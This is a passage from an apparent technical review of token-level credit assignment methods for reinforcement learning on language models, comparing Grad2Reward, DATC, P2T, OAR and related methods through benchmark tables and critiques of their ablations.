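| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ResearchQA | 41.2 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HealthBench | 44.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ResearchQA | 59.9 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 45.5 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ResearchQA | 63.3 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

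RuscaRL also gives one reward per response, but uses the criteria to guide which responses the policy generates during training. Zhang and colleagues tested on four datasets and repeated the grading with a Mistral model. Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 24 combinations of policy, dataset and grader, and beat RuscaRL in 20. This consistency is good evidence that the gains don't depend on one grader's quirks.

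However, both graders still score responses against lists of criteria, and an unreliable response can satisfy them. In the paper's example, a user who doesn't yet know their destination asks about malaria tablets. Zhang and colleagues praise the trained policy's answer for its accuracy, but the answer first says that chloroquine doesn't work against *P. falciparum*, one of the two malaria parasites it discusses, and later recommends chloroquine as effective against most strains.

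A better judge helped surprisingly little. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the policy, the average over the four datasets was 44.6 with a copy of the policy as judge and 45.3 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the P2T experiments, by contrast, changing the reward model changed the result by up to 3.8 points. The criteria may explain the difference, because deciding whether an answer tells the user to see a doctor is much easier than judging a step in a proof.

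GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many training steps as Grad2Reward to reach the same score. The saving in computation is smaller, because Grad2Reward runs a backward pass through the judge for each criterion that a response meets. If a question has eight responses that each meet ten criteria, that adds 80 backward passes.

The gains carried over to related datasets. After training on one set of medical questions, Grad2Reward scored 42.1 on HealthBench and GRPO scored 37.6. The evidence for transfer to questions with checkable answers is much weaker. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Grad2Reward scored 26.1% and GRPO scored 24.7%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

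For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model that scores complete solutions and attributed its score to the tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, this method beat three methods based on process reward models on four of six benchmarks and tied for the best result on a fifth. It also has the practical advantage of not needing labels for individual steps. But the comparison doesn't include the same reward model without token credit, so we can't tell how much the attribution contributed.

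### Directional credit on general instructions

Hu and colleagues tested DATC on general instructions from UltraFeedback, with Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B as policies. They started from both the base models, after a little supervised training, and the official instruction-tuned versions. DATC's weights on the advantage average 1 over each response, and in the main experiments they stay between 0.25 and 4. The table gives the average score from the training reward model and the win rates on two benchmarks, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with a fixed reference response:

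| Starting model | Reward score: GRPO / DATC | AlpacaEval: GRPO / DATC | Arena-Hard: GRPO / DATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 10.87 / 13.35 | 37.4% / 49.6% | 28.5% / 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 13.75 / 14.43 | 72.8% / 73.7% | 73.6% / 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 4.55 / 11.80 | 9.7% / 12.6% | 2.8% / 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 19.61 / 24.73 | 21.6% / 27.1% | 8.4% / 9.4% |

DATC scored higher throughout and added only 5.7% to 9.1% to the total GPU time. Its scores on AlpacaEval had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across three training runs. The improvement for the Qwen base model is far larger than that, but the 0.9-point gain for the instruction-tuned Qwen model is smaller. DATC's responses were shorter than GRPO's near the end of training, so longer answers don't explain the results for the base models.

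Hu and colleagues also trained the Qwen base model with P2T, with prefix differences (RED), and with two altered versions of DATC:

| Method | Reward score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.75 | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| Prefix differences | 6.14 | 13.2% | 22.3% |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% | 39.3% |
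| DATC, weights shuffled within each response | 10.73 | 32.6% | 27.0% |
| DATC, direction removed | −4.02 | 1.5% | 1.2% |

People agreed with this ranking. Seven evaluators chose the best of four anonymous responses to each of 120 prompts. DATC won 65% of the prompts, GRPO 17%, P2T 15% and prefix differences 3%. Choosing only a winner exaggerates the gaps, because a method that always came a close second would score 0%.

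P2T didn't improve on GRPO here, but this doesn't contradict its success in mathematics. P2T was designed for process reward models, and their step scores provided almost half of its gain. The reward model in this experiment scores only whole responses. If Hu and colleagues treated each response as a single step, the bonuses would also have been tiny, with the average token in a 500-token response receiving 0.1% of the score.

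Hu and colleagues' main objection to importance-based credit is that a token's importance to the reward model doesn't determine how the reward changes when the policy becomes more likely to write that token. Raising one token's probability lowers the probabilities of its competitors, so the effect on the reward depends on what those competitors are. In the earlier example, the policy completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon", whose inner product with the reward gradient is 0. If the padding token's inner product is −2, P2T's estimate for "Lyon" is +2, because almost any city is better than padding. DATC's credit for "Lyon" is −0.27, because the policy would usually have written "Paris".

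The version without direction isn't a fair test of importance-based credit, although it seems to support the objection strongly by leaving the policy worse than before reinforcement learning. It replaces DATC's signed credit with a product of two magnitudes, which is never negative, and multiplies this by the response's advantage to set the weights. Important tokens therefore get large weights in good responses and small weights in bad ones. If such a token appears equally often in both, training reinforces it much more than it suppresses it, whether or not it helps. P2T avoids this problem by giving its most influential tokens the largest rewards in good steps and the largest penalties in bad ones.

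The same asymmetry is useful in DATC. Suppose a token appears in one response with an advantage of 1 and in another with an advantage of −1. Under GRPO, the two updates roughly cancel. If the reward gradient favours the token, DATC might give it a weight of 4 in the first response and 0.25 in the second, for a net push of 3.75 towards writing it. DATC therefore learns from the reward model's gradient as well as from its scores. This may be why it raises the reward so quickly, but errors in the gradient can also directly distort the policy's updates.

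### Does credit need a sign?

P2T worked better without signs, scoring 53.8 compared with 52.6 for the signed version. Both beat step scores alone, which reached 50.6. P2T's benefit may therefore come from concentrating the update on influential tokens, whether or not each one helped. The step's score, positive or negative, already determines whether training should reinforce or suppress them.

The paper's explanation is the imbalance between positive and negative bonuses. For example, if tokens that lowered the score have 70% of the influence in a correct step with a score of 1, the signed bonuses add up to −0.2, which is a net penalty for that step. The default bonuses always add up to 0.5. Subtracting the average bonus within each step would remove the imbalance and show whether it matters.

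The "Lyon" example suggests a third possibility. P2T's sign shows whether a token is better than padding, but training requires a comparison with what the policy would otherwise have written. Nearly every sensible word may be better than padding, in which case the sign carries little useful information. DATC's sign, by contrast, comes from comparing the token with the policy's alternatives. Testing a signed P2T with the policy's average embedding in place of padding would help separate this explanation from the others.

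If concentrating credit on some tokens were all that mattered, random weights should also help. The P2T paper doesn't report a control with random or shuffled weights, but its result with the end-of-turn token is a rough substitute. That version also distributes the bonus unevenly, presumably favouring less relevant tokens, and it produced no gain. DATC with shuffled weights is a cleaner control, because it keeps the same weights and changes only which tokens get them. It did slightly worse than GRPO.

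Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, did test random weights. Their method, OAR, has no reward model. It measures how much each token affects the policy's own probabilities for the final answer, either by replacing the token with padding or by a gradient estimate, and gives influential tokens larger weights regardless of sign. These are average scores on mathematics benchmarks:

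| Policy | GRPO | Random weights | Gradient estimate | Exact replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 59.5 |

Random weights never helped, while unsigned influence added about 1.5 to 2.5 points. The random weights were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so they were probably less concentrated than OAR's, and the control is less strict than DATC's shuffling. Still, the two experiments together are good evidence that concentrating credit on arbitrary tokens doesn't help and that the choice of tokens matters. The gradient estimate also kept most of the gain from exact replacement, which is encouraging for methods that rely on the estimate.

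A second unsigned method gives similar results. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) weights each token by the size of the gradient of the final answer's loss, multiplied by the token's embedding. Over five models and six mathematics benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by 3.6 points compared with GRPO. The paper reports a very small p-value, but the 30 pairs of scores come from only five models, so the test gives little information about how much results vary between training runs.

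However, it isn't clear that influential tokens should get more credit. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) also keeps the response's advantage as the direction of the update, but gives smaller weights to tokens with higher counterfactual sensitivity. A comparison with OAR or GRAIL on the same model and data would be valuable.

Grad2Reward's ablation points the other way from P2T's. Zhang and colleagues replaced gradient times embedding, which has a sign, with the size of the gradient alone. The paper says that these unsigned versions clearly beat GRPO, but the row labelled as GRPO in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. With the GRPO scores from the main results instead, the averages over four datasets are:

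| Credit | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.7 |
| Size of the gradient, sum of absolute values | 41.3 |
| Size of the gradient, Euclidean length | 41.9 |
| Gradient times embedding | 44.6 |

Unsigned credit gave no clear benefit here, while signed credit added 2.9 points. But the unsigned versions also leave out the embedding, so the missing sign may not explain the difference. Using the absolute value of gradient times embedding would isolate the effect of the sign. How each method uses its credit may also matter. Grad2Reward computes attributions only for criteria the response meets and puts the scores through a softmax, so without signs, words that counted against the verdict can get the largest rewards.

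Higher benchmark scores don't show that any of these methods finds the tokens that caused success. Zhang argues in a survey that the verdicts of judges and process reward models remain proxies for credit unless researchers check them against interventions or new continuations. Li, Kang and colleagues ran such a check on 500 responses. They replaced tokens with the policy's second choice, let the policy finish the solution again, and recorded whether the correctness of the answer changed. Tokens with high OAR scores included considerably more of these turning points than tokens where the policy was uncertain. The same test would work for P2T and DATC, and would show how often a token with a positive sign actually helped.

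### When the weights become too concentrated

Many researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning save memory with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Lafuente-Mercado argues that this can make token credit unreliable when it is based on the policy's own output probabilities. The added weights change those probabilities only slightly, so the credit mostly reflects the frozen model or very small differences that normalisation exaggerates.

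In a test on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, three such signals had average effective-token ratios between 0.05 and 0.07, as if only 5% to 7% of the tokens counted. ARCA, which measures how much the added weights change each token's hidden state, had a ratio of 0.33. Neither ARCA nor the three more concentrated signals improved accuracy over equal weights, which solved 62% of the test problems. ARCA solved 59%, and the other three solved between 52% and 60%. With 200 problems and a single training run, differences of a few points are weak evidence.

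This problem shouldn't affect reward-model gradients in the same way, because they come from a separate model and don't shrink when the policy stays close to its starting point. DATC's experiments all used LoRA and still produced large gains. DATC also limits its weights, which prevents extreme concentration. If every weight is between 0.25 and 4 and the average is 1, the effective-token ratio can't fall below about 0.31. P2T has no such limit, so a single token can receive nearly all of a step's bonus. Reporting the ratio for P2T's weights would show whether a few tokens receive most of the bonus, and so whether concentration can explain how such small bonuses add 3.2 points.
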